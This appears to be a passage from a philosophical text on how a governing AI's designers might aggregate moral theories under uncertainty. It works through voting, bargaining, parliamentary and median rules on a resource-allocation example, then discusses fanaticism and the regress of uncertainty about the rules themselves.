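Designers who have listed the theories, given them credences and chosen a scale still need an aggregation rule. One such rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, requires scores that can be added across theories. Several other rules work without a common scale, and one works without credences.

### Six rules, one decision

These are the 0-to-1 scores for the resource decision again:

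| | Credence | Expand | Mix | Preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-welfare view | 0.48 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bounded-value view | 0.42 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Rights view | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives Mix 0.68, Expand 0.48 and Preserve 0.44, so the AI mixes.

Under the rule that philosophers call My Favourite Theory, the AI follows the most probable theory. Total welfare has the highest credence, so the AI expands, and the other two theories have no influence. Less probable theories have no influence even when the favourite theory is neutral. MacAskill and colleagues describe a case in which A and B are both permissible according to the favourite theory, but B is wrong according to a rival. The rule treats A and B as equally good, although only B carries any moral risk. Defenders of the rule fix this by using the next most probable theory to break ties.

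My Favourite Option picks the option that is most likely to be best. Expand is best with probability 0.48, Preserve with 0.42 and Mix with 0.10, so the AI again expands. Dividing a theory into versions that agree makes no difference here, because their credences add up, but dividing an option can change the choice. Suppose the AI could expand by building either dense cities or scattered towns, and the credence in total welfare is split equally between a version that favours the cities and one that favours the towns. Each kind of expansion then has a 0.24 chance of being best, so the AI chooses Preserve, which still has a 0.42 chance.

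Neither of these rules accounts for how much better one option is than another. Mix would lose even if it scored 0.99 on both the total-welfare and bounded-value views.

The Borda rule, adapted from a voting method, uses each theory's whole ranking. An option's score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. With three options, the best gets 2, the middle one 0 and the worst −2. Weighted by credence, Expand's total is 0.48 × 2 − 0.42 × 2 − 0.10 × 2 = −0.08, Mix's is 0.20 and Preserve's is −0.12, so the AI chooses Mix.

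The Borda rule is easy to manipulate by adding options. Suppose someone adds Wasteful Expand, a copy of Expand that wastes some of the resources, takes a few more risks and overrides a few more people's claims. All three theories rank it below Expand, but total welfare still ranks it above Mix. Adding this option makes the AI choose Expand, because Expand's total rises to 0.92 and Mix's only to 0.24.

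Maximin chooses the option whose lowest score on any theory is highest. The lowest score is 0.6 for Mix and 0 for the other two, so the AI chooses Mix. This rule ignores credences, and it requires the theories to share a zero as well as a unit. Subtracting 1 from every total-welfare score doesn't change the choice under expected choiceworthiness, but under maximin the lowest scores become 0 for Expand, −0.4 for Mix and −1 for Preserve, so the AI chooses Expand.

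Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, treats the theories as if they were parties negotiating a joint decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to moral theories. The designers give each theory a disagreement score, d, which is what it would get if the negotiations failed. The AI then picks the option with the largest product of gains over those scores, each raised to the power of the theory's credence:

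N(A) = (s₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (s₂(A) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (sₙ(A) − dₙ)^pₙ

With every disagreement score at 0, Mix gets 0.6^0.48 × 0.7^0.42 × 1^0.10 = 0.67. Expand and Preserve both get 0, because each leaves at least one theory with no gain.

The table shows what each rule needs and how far the credence in total welfare could move without changing the choice, if the credence in the rights view stays at 0.10.

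| Rule | Inputs | Choice | Credence in total welfare that gives the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Credences; scores with a common unit | Mix | 0.21 to 0.66 |
| Most probable theory | Credences; the favourite theory's best option | Expand | Above 0.45 |
| Option most probably best | Credences; each theory's best option | Expand | Above 0.45 |
| Borda | Credences; each theory's full ranking | Mix | 0.40 to 0.55 |
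| Worst-off theory | Scores with a common unit and zero | Mix | Any |
| Nash bargaining | Credences; scores; a disagreement point | Mix | Any between 0 and 0.90 |

### What bargaining needs instead of a scale

Multiplying one theory's scores by 10 multiplies every option's Nash product by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025), Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is bad. If she gives shares f, c and m of her money to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets, her choice scores 10f − 10c + 3m under total utilitarianism and −10f + 10c + 3m under anti-natalism.

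If the money were split equally between the theories, half would go to fertility treatment and half to contraception. The effects would cancel, so the result would score 0 on both theories. The bargaining solution is to spend everything on malaria nets, which scores 3 on both. Expected choiceworthiness also favours the nets on these numbers. But multiplying the anti-natalist scores by 10 makes expected choiceworthiness favour spending everything on contraception, while the bargaining solution stays the same.

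Bargaining also passes the test that My Favourite Theory fails, because two identical versions of a theory, each with a credence of 0.24, contribute the same amount to the product as one version with a credence of 0.48.

The drawback is that somebody has to choose the disagreement point. When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what would happen if talks broke down, but moral theories don't actually negotiate, so there is no such fact to rely on. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, which lead to different policies in the resource decision.

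One candidate is each theory's worst available score, which is the 0 used above. Adding Ruin, the option that fills the settlements with suffering, lowers the worst score on total welfare, so Preserve looks like a large gain on that theory. Mix then beats Preserve by only 0.84 to 0.81, instead of 0.67 to 0. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring options that are worse than some alternative on every theory, which would remove Ruin's influence.

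Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that if the theories reach no deal, each should control a share of the resources equal to its credence. Suppose the scores vary in proportion to how much of the stock the AI treats in each way. Expanding 48% of the stock, preserving 42% and mixing 10% would then score 0.54 on total welfare, 0.49 on bounded value and 0.18 on rights. Of the three options, only Mix beats all three scores.

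The disagreement point could also be doing nothing, which here means Preserve. Preserve is already the best option on the bounded-value view, so no other option is a gain on that view, and the AI chooses Preserve even if its credence in bounded value is only 0.01. An official who can define what counts as doing nothing can therefore decide the policy.

Bargaining can also fail to give an answer if the AI must pick a single option. Suppose the designers add a theory with a credence of 0.0001 on which developing untouched worlds is always wrong, so that Expand and Mix both score 0. Zero raised to any positive power is zero, so all three options now have a product of 0 and the rule can't choose between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by including lotteries among the options. The AI would then almost always choose Mix, but would have about a 1 in 3,800 chance of choosing Preserve.

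Lotteries are harder to accept when there are only two options. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst score, the bargaining solution is to follow each theory with a probability equal to its credence. A government that was 90% confident that a policy was monstrous would therefore have a 10% chance of adopting it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. (Ecoffet and Lehman have tested a related rule, Nash voting, in trained agents, along with one based on variance.)

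### The moral parliament

In the parliamentary model, which Bostrom (2009) describes in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote. In his example, someone with a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in total utilitarianism lives mostly selfishly but gives some income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates trade influence on other issues for these donations.

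Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists would have no reason to trade. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that the vote is a lottery, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions. But the parliament actually always takes the option with the most votes, so an option with fewer votes can't win by chance.

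*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the model and tests it on a dinner order. Kira has a credence of 0.4 that only human welfare matters, 0.3 that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 0.1 that all animals matter, and 0.2 that eating pork is always forbidden. Her favourite theory recommends the pork pie. Linguine with clams is the option most likely to be permissible, with a probability of 0.5. Newberry and Ord expect a parliament to settle on lentil curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

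In the resource decision, the parliament would have 48 delegates for total welfare, 42 for bounded value and 10 for rights. If they made no deal, they would expect a lottery with a 48% chance of Expand, 42% of Preserve and 10% of Mix. The lottery's expected scores for the three groups are 0.54, 0.49 and 0.18, the same as for dividing the resources. Every group prefers Mix to that lottery, so they could all accept a deal to vote for Mix.

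But they could accept other deals, and the model doesn't determine which one they would reach. Newberry and Ord concede that specifying the parliament fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. Voting systems also generally reward people for misstating their preferences. Newberry and Ord avoid this by stipulating what the delegates know and do, which is harder in a working system. Someone who programmed the total-welfare delegates to reject all but the most generous offers could shift the bargain towards Expand without changing the credences.

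### Fanaticism

Fanaticism occurs when a theory with very low credence decides the outcome because its stakes are enormous. The designers' credence in the theory against developing untouched worlds is 0.0001. Suppose that, on a scale where the other theories run from 0 to 1, this theory assigns 0 to Preserve and −10,000 to the other two options. This lowers the expected choiceworthiness of Mix by 1, from 0.68 to about −0.32, while Preserve stays at 0.44, so the AI chooses Preserve.

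Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives a similar case with two theories:

| | Moderate theory (credence 0.99999) | Fanatical theory (credence 0.00001) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Second option | 5 | 1,000,000 | **15** |

Infinite scores cause a worse problem, because they can leave an option with no defined expected score. This happens if an AI has some credence in a theory that scores the option at plus infinity and some in another that scores it at minus infinity, and it could happen to every option. Number systems that allow arithmetic with infinite quantities can make the expected scores defined again, but Baker points out that the theories with infinite stakes then determine every choice.

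MacAskill and colleagues respond that the same problem arises under factual uncertainty, so any solution to it there should also work for moral uncertainty. Baker tests the main proposed solutions and finds a drawback in each.

**Limiting every theory's scores.** If every theory's scores had a modest upper limit, no theory could dominate the decision. But the total-welfare view has no upper limit, so the designers would have to give it, and every other unlimited theory, a credence of exactly 0.

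**Discounting small probabilities.** The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk lets a cautious agent give unlikely outcomes less weight than their probability. If the weight stays above 0, an unlikely outcome with large enough stakes still determines the choice. If the weight falls to 0 for very small probabilities, an agent offered a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom ignores the doom and treats the penny as free.

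**Flattening the scores.** The AI could flatten each score x with a curve such as 100 × tanh(x/100), which levels off at 100 and −100. In Baker's case, the million becomes 100, and the first option wins by about 10 to 5. But the curve also hides differences that ought to matter. Suppose one theory, with a credence of 0.49, puts the first option ahead by 100,000, and another, with a credence of 0.51, puts the second ahead by 10,000. After flattening, both gaps are 100, and the second option wins by 51 to 49. An AI that was unsure whether to flatten its scores would also face the original problem again when deciding between flattened and unflattened scores.

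**Ignoring theories known to be false.** People may know that a stranger who promises astronomical rewards for their wallet is lying, even if they can't give this a probability of exactly 1. Baker doubts that anyone similarly knows every high-stakes moral theory to be false. Any theory has an amplified version that implies the same choices and the same reasons but on which everything matters a million times more. The usual ways of testing a theory can't distinguish the two.

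**Normalising.** Statistical rules prevent takeovers but, as in Meursault's case, they also hide how much is at stake on each theory. Baker imagines someone torn between Peter Singer's demanding view of what we owe the poor and Dudeism, a mock religion that recommends taking it easy. If this person has equal credence in both, normalisation gives both views equal influence over how they spend the day.

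Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, attributes the fault to the source of the scores. Decision theory normally uses numbers that describe what the decision-maker wants. Makins would therefore replace a theory's own score for an option with how much the agent would desire the option if the theory were true. A person needn't care a million times more about something just because a theory scores it a million times higher. This is reasonable advice for a person, but it suits a governing AI badly, since its designers added the safeguard because they weren't sure it would want the right things.

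### Rules that discard extreme scores

Another response is to stop averaging. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, return to the firefighting robot, now in a residential building. It can go right, where one person has collapsed, or left, where there is a 50% chance that four people are trapped. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, which assigns −1 to left and −2 to right. It has a credence of 0.01 in a theory of strict duties, which assigns −10,000 to left, because the robot would be abandoning someone in plain sight, and −1,000 to right. Averaging gives expected scores of −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right.

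They call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options one starts with, somebody could add theories with a combined credence of at most k that would then determine the ranking by themselves. They prove four results:

- Maximising expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k above 0, however small.
- So is maximin. It ignores credences, so one sufficiently gloomy theory is enough.
- A trimmed mean, which leaves out the theories with the highest and lowest scores for an option, up to a credence of k at each end, resists added theories with a combined credence of up to k. It is fanatical for anything above that.
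- The highest median isn't fanatical for any k below 0.5. This rule picks the option with the best middle score, where theories with at most half the credence score the option higher and theories with at most half score it lower.

With either of the last two rules (and k at 0.1), the robot goes left.

In the resource decision, the median scores are 0.7 for Mix, 0.2 for Preserve and 0 for Expand. But if the credence in total welfare rose from 0.48 to 0.51, every median would be that view's score, and the AI would expand. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that once a theory has more than half the credence, the other theories have no effect on the median, however high the stakes are according to them. They suspect that moderate trimming is the best compromise.

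Their trimming formula needs a small correction because it removes the extreme theories without scaling up the remaining credences to sum to 1. For example, suppose k is 0.1 and three theories have credences of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Option A scores 10, 9.8 and 11 on these theories, and option B scores 9.5, 9.6 and 9.7. The formula drops the second and third theories for A, giving 0.8 × 10 = 8, but only the third for B, giving 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 9.6 = 8.56. It therefore ranks B first, although A scores higher on every theory. Dividing each total by the remaining credence corrects the ranking, giving 10 for A and 9.51 for B.

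### The case for following large stakes

Some philosophers think the fanatical answer is correct. People wear seatbelts even though they probably won't crash, and Makins notes that the same sensitivity to stakes lets unlikely theories take over. If a 10% chance that a policy is an atrocity should stop an AI, a 1% chance of something far worse presumably should too, and it is hard to say where this reasoning stops applying.

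Newberry and Ord cite a result that makes the difficulty precise. The philosopher Nick Beckstead showed that every approach to factual uncertainty is reckless, is timid or leads to circular preferences. Suppose an agent starts with a guaranteed good outcome and can repeatedly trade it for one that is slightly less likely but ten times as good. Each trade looks sensible, but if each one reduces the probability by 1%, the chance of getting anything after 1,000 trades is about 1 in 23,000. An agent who accepts the final gamble is reckless. An agent who refuses some trade along the way is timid, because a tiny drop in probability outweighs a tenfold gain. An agent who accepts every trade but prefers the original outcome to the final gamble has circular preferences.

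Kaczmarek and colleagues describe the debate about fanaticism as unsettled. Baker notes that anyone who accepts fanaticism would have to make research into high-stakes theories a top priority, including those found in comparative religion and mysticism, and then live by whichever theory prevailed.

The defence is more convincing for factual stakes than for moral ones. If a disease might kill a million people, there is evidence for that figure. Nothing comparable supports multiplying a moral theory's scores. Gustafsson points out that the standard arguments for utilitarianism don't favour it over a version whose scores are a thousand times larger. A theory may therefore take over a governing AI's decisions because of a number that a designer could just as reasonably have made much smaller.

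### Plans that are worse on every theory

Rules that avoid comparing scores across theories escape fanaticism, but Gustafsson argues that they can make an AI follow a plan that it knows to be worse whichever theory is true. The earlier case against variance normalisation, with its safe option (4 on both theories) and its partisan option (5 on the theory the news supports, 1 on the other), is an instance of a general argument. Let the news raise one theory's credence from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε, where ε is less than 1/4:

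1. An AI that follows the more probable theory will take the partisan option whatever the news is.
2. If the first theory is true, the news supports it with probability 1/2 + ε. The plan's expected score on that theory is therefore (1/2 + ε) × 5 + (1/2 − ε) × 1 = 3 + 4ε.
3. This is less than 4, the score for always playing safe. The same holds for the second theory.

The argument doesn't require comparing a score on one theory with a score on the other. It also applies to My Favourite Option, the Borda rule, and range and variance normalisation over the available options, because with two options all of these choose the one that the more probable theory prefers. Nash bargaining does slightly better but still fails. With ε at 0.1 and each theory's worst score as the disagreement point, it chooses the partisan option with probability 0.6, so the plan scores 3.64 on both theories.

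The same problem arises in a longer version of Gustafsson's case, which may seem less contrived because the AI's options don't depend on the news. Chance decides after the news which theory the partisan option serves. That option scores 7 on the theory it serves and 1 on the other, while the safe option scores 6 on both. An AI that follows the more probable theory takes the partisan option when it serves that theory and the safe option otherwise. This plan scores 5 + 3ε on each theory, which is less than the safe option's 6 whenever ε is less than 1/3.

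A critic could also question the probability in the second step. Before the news arrives, each result has a probability of 1/2, so perhaps the AI should use 1/2 when it evaluates its plan on either theory. Gustafsson replies that this test would rule out maximising expected choiceworthiness even if scores were fully comparable. The test also leaves out the AI's own view that the evidence is more likely to support the true theory than the false one.

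Another reply is to choose a plan before the news and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that this gives one moment a special status and makes the agent ignore moral evidence. A special starting date might be acceptable for a governing AI, which could have a founding charter, but ignoring moral evidence is a serious fault in a system meant to guard against value error. Comparing options over the whole sequence, the remedy mentioned earlier for variance normalisation, also has a drawback, because it lets options that the AI can no longer take affect what it should do.

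In response to a related argument by Gustafsson, MacAskill and colleagues say that whether an agent ends up with a bad sequence of choices depends on whether it should look ahead and choose the best sequence, which they consider a separate question. But in Gustafsson's case the AI can already see the problem before the news arrives, and looking ahead helps only if it can commit itself to choosing the safe option.

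Grouping decisions helps for the same reason. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a budget on reducing extinction risk or on helping local homeless people. If she bargains over each choice separately, she flips a coin for each, with an expected score of 0 on both theories. If she bargains over both together, she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories, because she follows each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory. But a governing AI can't bargain over all its decisions at once, so somebody has to decide which ones to group.

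Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as the scale stays the same. A plan's total is a weighted average of its expected scores on the theories, so a plan that is worse than another on every theory always has a lower total. This holds even if the scale is arbitrary. Gustafsson concludes that the rule may be the best available despite its arbitrary element. If an AI makes thousands of connected decisions while revising its credences, avoiding the problem is a good reason for its designers to fix some scale and keep it, provided they also limit how much a very improbable theory can contribute.

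### Where each rule is weakest

The table lists the error to which each rule is most exposed, with an example from the resource decision.

| Rule | Most exposed to | Example | Well protected against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Wrong scale | Using the raw scores changes Mix to Expand | Splitting of theories |
| Most probable theory | Splitting of theories | Dividing total welfare into two versions changes Expand to Preserve | Wrong scale |
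| Option most probably best | Wrong credences | Moving just over 3 points of credence from total welfare to bounded value changes Expand to Preserve | Splitting of theories |
| Borda | Added options | Proposing Wasteful Expand changes Mix to Expand | Wrong scale |
| Worst-off theory | Wrong scale | Subtracting 1 from the total-welfare scores changes Mix to Expand | Wrong credences |
| Highest median | Wrong credences | Raising total welfare from 0.48 to 0.51 changes Mix to Expand | Splitting of theories |
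| Nash bargaining | Strategic behaviour | Making "do nothing" the disagreement point changes Mix to Preserve | Splitting of theories |
| Moral parliament | Strategic behaviour | Programming the total-welfare delegates to hold out shifts the deal towards Expand | Splitting of theories |

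## Being uncertain about the rule itself

Every aggregation rule is badly exposed to some kind of error, so designers may well be unsure which one to use. The choice matters because, in the resource decision, some rules lead to Mix and others to Expand.

The designers could treat rules the way the safeguard treats moral theories. Suppose they have narrowed the list to three and give a credence of 0.40 to maximising expected choiceworthiness, 0.35 to following the most probable theory, and 0.25 to picking the option most likely to be best. If the AI follows the most probable rule, it maximises expected choiceworthiness and chooses Mix. If it picks the option that the right rule is most likely to recommend, it chooses Expand, because the other two rules both favour Expand and have a combined credence of 0.60. The designers therefore need a view about how to combine rules. If they are unsure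 about that too, they need a procedure for a third level, and they may be uncertain at every level above it.

### The argument premise by premise

Philosophers call this the metanormative regress. Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* (2024) gives a careful version of it that distinguishes norms by their order. A norm is a principle that sorts options into permissible and impermissible. A first-order norm, such as "maximise expected welfare", responds to an agent's factual beliefs but not to her moral beliefs. A second-order norm, such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness", also responds to her moral beliefs. A third-order norm responds to her beliefs about second-order norms, and so on.

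A norm is internal if it applies only to people who believe it, or believe its verdict, strongly enough, and external if it applies to people whatever they believe about it. Internalism is the view that every true norm is internal, and Tarsney tries to refute it. His agent is "unbounded", meaning that reasoning takes her no time or effort and she makes no logical mistakes, but she has no special insight into which moral principles are true.

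1. An option is rationally permissible for her only if some true norm authorises it and her beliefs bring the option within that norm's reach.
2. Suppose internalism is true and she has some credence in a rival norm, of the same order, that forbids the option. Then the option is outside the authorising norm's reach unless a true norm of a higher order, which does apply to her, authorises the option in light of her uncertainty.
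3. So if she has credence in a forbidding norm at every order up to some level, only a norm above that level, with no forbidding rival at its own order, can make the option permissible.
4. Rationality requires her to have at least a little credence, at every order, in some norm that forbids any given option.
5. So if internalism is true, an unbounded agent with fully rational beliefs is never permitted to do anything.
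6. But such an agent can at least sometimes choose rationally.
7. So internalism is false, and at least one norm applies to people whatever they believe about it.

Tarsney thinks the first premise is trivial and that few people will deny that rational choice is possible. He expects people to resist the second and fourth steps instead.

The second step assumes that people can't guide their behaviour by a principle they doubt without first taking the doubt into account. There is an important exception when every norm in which the agent has credence at some order permits an option. She can then choose it and stop there, so the regress starts only when the norms disagree. In the resource decision, the designers would not have needed to decide between their three rules if all three had led to Mix.

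Tarsney supports the fourth step by pointing out that we have much less evidence in moral theory than in the physical sciences, where certainty is already out of reach. He adds that the argument would still work even if only some people were uncertain at every order, provided that complete paralysis would be an absurd penalty for their uncertainty.

One escape would be to let the agent ignore a forbidding norm if her credence in it was below a threshold of, say, 0.01. Tarsney lists this among several escapes he doesn't find promising. Designers could program it easily, but it wouldn't help with rules that have credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Someone would also have to justify a threshold of 0.01 rather than 0.001.

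No real agent is unbounded, but Tarsney argues that the conclusion carries over to people. Internalism demands more deliberation than externalism, so it would be odd if internalism were true only of agents who are worse at deliberating. A governing AI with a lot of computing power would be closer to the idealised agent than any person is. The extra computing power would not make it certain about morality, since the idealised agent isn't certain either.

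### The same regress for designers

Tarsney's argument concerns one agent's doubts, whereas Robinson's, in *The AI-design regress*, starts from people's disagreement about which moral decisions an AI should make and which methods would produce those decisions. She holds that designers should avoid arbitrary choices where people disagree, and this requirement starts the regress.

Arbitrariness would be objectionable, as the example of a governing AI shows. Suppose the AI expands, and a citizen who wanted Preserve asks why. "Because more good lives are always better" gives her a reason she can argue with. But if the answer is "Because the designers needed some rule and this one was simple to program", she has to live with a policy without being given any reason for it.

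Designers can't expect the disagreement to go away. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* covers cases in which AI systems greatly affect people's wellbeing and can spread those effects unjustly through institutions. Many of the opposing moral outlooks here are coherent and compatible with basic liberal values such as freedom of thought. The article follows the philosopher John Rawls in treating this kind of disagreement as a permanent condition of modern societies.

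The regress begins when the designers try to find a better answer for the citizen. They adopt a method, such as surveying the public for credences and maximising expected choiceworthiness, instead of installing their own favourite policy. But people disagree about methods too. One person thinks the AI should try to work out what is morally right, and another thinks it should carry out the result of a fair vote. To avoid choosing between these methods arbitrarily, the designers need a further method, and people will disagree about that as well.

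Robinson's *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence* examines a choice of this kind, between epistemic solutions, which aim at the truth, and political ones. She finds that designers could defend either kind on grounds of procedural justice, closeness to the moral truth, acceptability to everyone, predictability or safety, so these grounds don't settle the choice. She concludes that designers are choosing between morally risky designs, and that building an AI to decide such matters always carries moral risk.

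This regress would arise even if no one were uncertain. If every designer were sure that the total-welfare view was correct and that maximising expected welfare was the right way to act on it, many citizens would still disagree with them on both points. Removing the designers' own doubts would therefore not solve the problem.

Robinson complains that the existing stopping points are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and it is hard to avoid both faults at once. Designers can easily build the first rule they think of, but they will find it hard to defend. If they try to account for every level of uncertainty, they may end up with a well-justified method that they can't turn into a working program. The philosophers' proposals differ in which fault is worse.

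### Stopping before the first rule

The philosopher Brian Weatherson would prevent the regress from starting. On his view, moral uncertainty doesn't change what a person ought to do, because the true first-order norms apply to everyone regardless of belief or evidence. In an example from Tarsney, eating factory-farmed meat is permissible and slightly better for you than any other diet. Weatherson's view then implies that you ought to eat it, even if you have heard compelling arguments that it is a serious wrong and almost entirely believe them.

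Weatherson argues in his defence that defenders of any theory will end up judging people by a standard those people may sincerely reject. A utilitarian has to judge people who doubt utilitarianism, and a philosopher who recommends a second-order rule has to judge people who doubt that rule. If some standard has to apply to people who don't accept it, second-order rules have no obvious advantage over the true moral theory.

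This view is coherent as an account of what people ought to do, but it tells designers only that a governing AI should follow the true moral theory. They can't implement that instruction because they don't know which theory is true, which is why they wanted a safeguard.

Tarsney thinks a case by Abelard Podgorski is close to decisive against Weatherson's view. In this case, an agent has equal credence in two theories and must choose between a safe option, which scores 0, and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes.

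| | Score if the gamble ends one way | Score if it ends the other way | Expected score of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Second theory | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

The safe option is better on both theories, so Weatherson's view requires it whichever theory is true. But if the agent knows that the gamble ends the first way exactly when the first theory is true, the gamble is certain to score 1. Weatherson's view then requires her to choose an option she knows to be worse. Tarsney notes that Robinson takes the opposite view of how much such cases show.

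Whoever is right about that, the case matters for anyone writing the scoring functions. If the AI stores one expected score per theory and then averages across theories, the gamble gets −0.5 and the AI chooses the safe option. To get the right answer, it has to average over combinations of facts and theories. Only two combinations are possible here, each with a probability of 0.5 and a score of 1, so the average is 1. Less extreme dependence between facts and theories is probably common. For example, evidence that a species can suffer might raise the credence in theories that protect it and also worsen the forecast of what a policy will do to it.

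### One principle that applies regardless of belief

Tarsney's own solution gives external force to a single norm, the enkratic principle, and leaves the rest of the second-order project intact. In its simplest form, the principle requires anyone who is certain that they ought to choose an option to choose it. Tarsney generalises it to cases of uncertainty, using the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness as his example.

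This principle gives a verdict on every option in every decision, and it applies even to people who think it is mistaken. No third-order norm is therefore needed, and the regress ends at the second level.

Any other norm would also end the regress if philosophers declared it external, so Tarsney needs a reason for choosing this one. He argues that rationality is responding appropriately to one's beliefs about objective reasons. An objective reason is anything that counts for or against an option, such as the lives it would support or the claims it would override. The belief that a certain rule for handling uncertainty is correct isn't a belief about objective reasons. For example, a designer might be convinced that the AI should follow the most probable theory and conclude that Mix is an irrational choice. She hasn't thereby found an objective reason against Mix, so Tarsney thinks she can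 be rationally required to choose it despite her conviction.

He also has an argument against internalism that doesn't involve a regress. A general theory of rationality applies to everyone, including people who reject it, unless nobody can be wrong about what rationality requires. Suppose norms applied only to people with a credence of at least 0.5 in them. Someone who knew this and had a credence of 0.47 that she was required to do something could infer with certainty that she wasn't required to do it. That inference looks like a mistake. And if believing that an option is rational were enough to make it rational, it would be unclear what the belief was about.

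I think externalism as a general view follows from this argument, but the further step to one particular rule is much weaker.

Tarsney presents expected choiceworthiness only as an illustration, and says that his argument would be much the same with a principle that allowed caution or ignored tiny probabilities. He himself leans towards a principle based on stochastic dominance. It forbids an option only if some alternative is at least as likely to reach each level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach at least one.

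In the resource decision, on the 0-to-1 scales, that principle permits all three options, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness permits only Mix. Expand has the best chance of scoring 1, and Mix is the only option certain to score at least 0.6. Preserve has a better chance than Mix of scoring 1, and a better chance than Expand (0.52 against 0.48) of scoring at least 0.2. Tarsney believes that the two principles agree closely under normal conditions, which are more complicated than this example with three theories. But designers still have to choose which principle to program, and they can't settle that by arguing that some second-order principle has external force.

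Expected choiceworthiness also requires a common scale. Tarsney places every theory on one universal scale and treats doubts about how theories compare as doubts about which version of a theory is true. The versions differ only in how much everything matters. This makes the principle complete, but it turns the problem of the scale into a problem of credences. Designers would need a credence for the version of the total-welfare view on which its stakes equal those of the rights view, another for the version on which they are ten times as large, and so on.

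The enkratic principle does fairly well on Robinson's implementation standard once those credences exist. Whether it is arbitrary, which is the other standard, depends partly on who is asking. Tarsney's account of rationality may satisfy a philosopher, but a citizen who rejects the principle would learn from it only that the principle applies to her anyway.

### Doubt that stops by itself

Andrew Sepielli points out in The Philosophers' Magazine that people who are uncertain about nearly everything still act, and seldom feel that they are taking a blind leap. He explains this by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. We are dispositionally uncertain about any claim we wouldn't bet our lives on, while conscious uncertainty involves a feeling of being without direction. Sepielli is dispositionally uncertain about what the strings on a guitar are, but he can simply play a chord on one. With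 a banjo, he is consciously uncertain and has to try to play one.

People need a rule only for the uncertainty they are conscious of, which normally runs out after a level or two, so the regress ends for psychological reasons. Sepielli doesn't think this makes the resulting action any less risky. If a doctor had doubts about whether a medicine was safe for your child, you wouldn't be reassured to learn that a large coffee had made them go away.

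Sepielli concludes that higher-order rules postpone moral recklessness without eliminating it, and that postponing it is worthwhile. Someone who acts without consulting a higher rule isn't choosing at random. The doubtful doctor may be unsure whether to prescribe the medicine, but she knows not to prescribe turpentine. In effect, she relies on some rule without considering the alternatives. Once she finds several rules plausible, it would be strange to act on one as though the others had no chance of being right. Combining them is better by her own standards, even though she has to take the method of combination on trust. Sepielli compares the extra thought to gathering evidence, which is almost always worth something to the person who does it.

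Tarsney accepts this for people with limited time and ability, but finds it much less plausible that an agent with unlimited reasoning power could never be fully rational.

An AI's program stops at the highest level its designers coded, whether or not anything in the AI resembles a feeling of direction. If anyone took a rule on trust, the designers did, before the AI made any decisions. On Sepielli's account, they should add a level when they are aware of serious alternatives at the level below. In the resource decision, that would justify a procedure for combining the three rules. A fourth or fifth level would be harder to justify, because the designers probably have no definite alternatives in mind at that point.

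Sepielli separates all this from what he calls the inconsistency problem. Suppose an adviser gives you one rule to use when you are unsure about morality, and a higher rule to use when you are unsure about the first. The two can conflict, and any choice between them seems to cause trouble. The designers face this problem if they write both "maximise expected choiceworthiness" and "choose the option that most of your credence in rules supports" into the AI's specification. With the credences above, one instruction leads to Mix and the other to Expand, so the specification has to make clear which takes priority.

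### When the levels converge

The most hopeful response is to keep adding levels, using a further rule to combine the verdicts of the rules below it, in the hope that the disagreement shrinks, as it sometimes does. Suppose two moral views score an option 10 and 2, and the designers are unsure which of two rules should combine these scores. An optimistic rule gives the higher score a weight of 0.7 and the lower one 0.3, so its verdict is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. A cautious rule gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so its verdict is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. The original scores differ by 8, and the two verdicts differ by 2.4.

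The designers are now unsure whether the option deserves 7.6 or 5.2, so they apply the same two rules to those numbers and get 6.88 and 6.16. Each further level reduces the gap to 30% of its previous size. The table shows these results and those for another pair of rules, an equal-weight average and the minimum.

| Level | Optimistic rule | Cautious rule | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
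| 1 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 6.88 | 6.16 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.66 | 6.45 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 6.60 | 6.53 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Limit | 6.57 | 6.57 | 2 | 2 |

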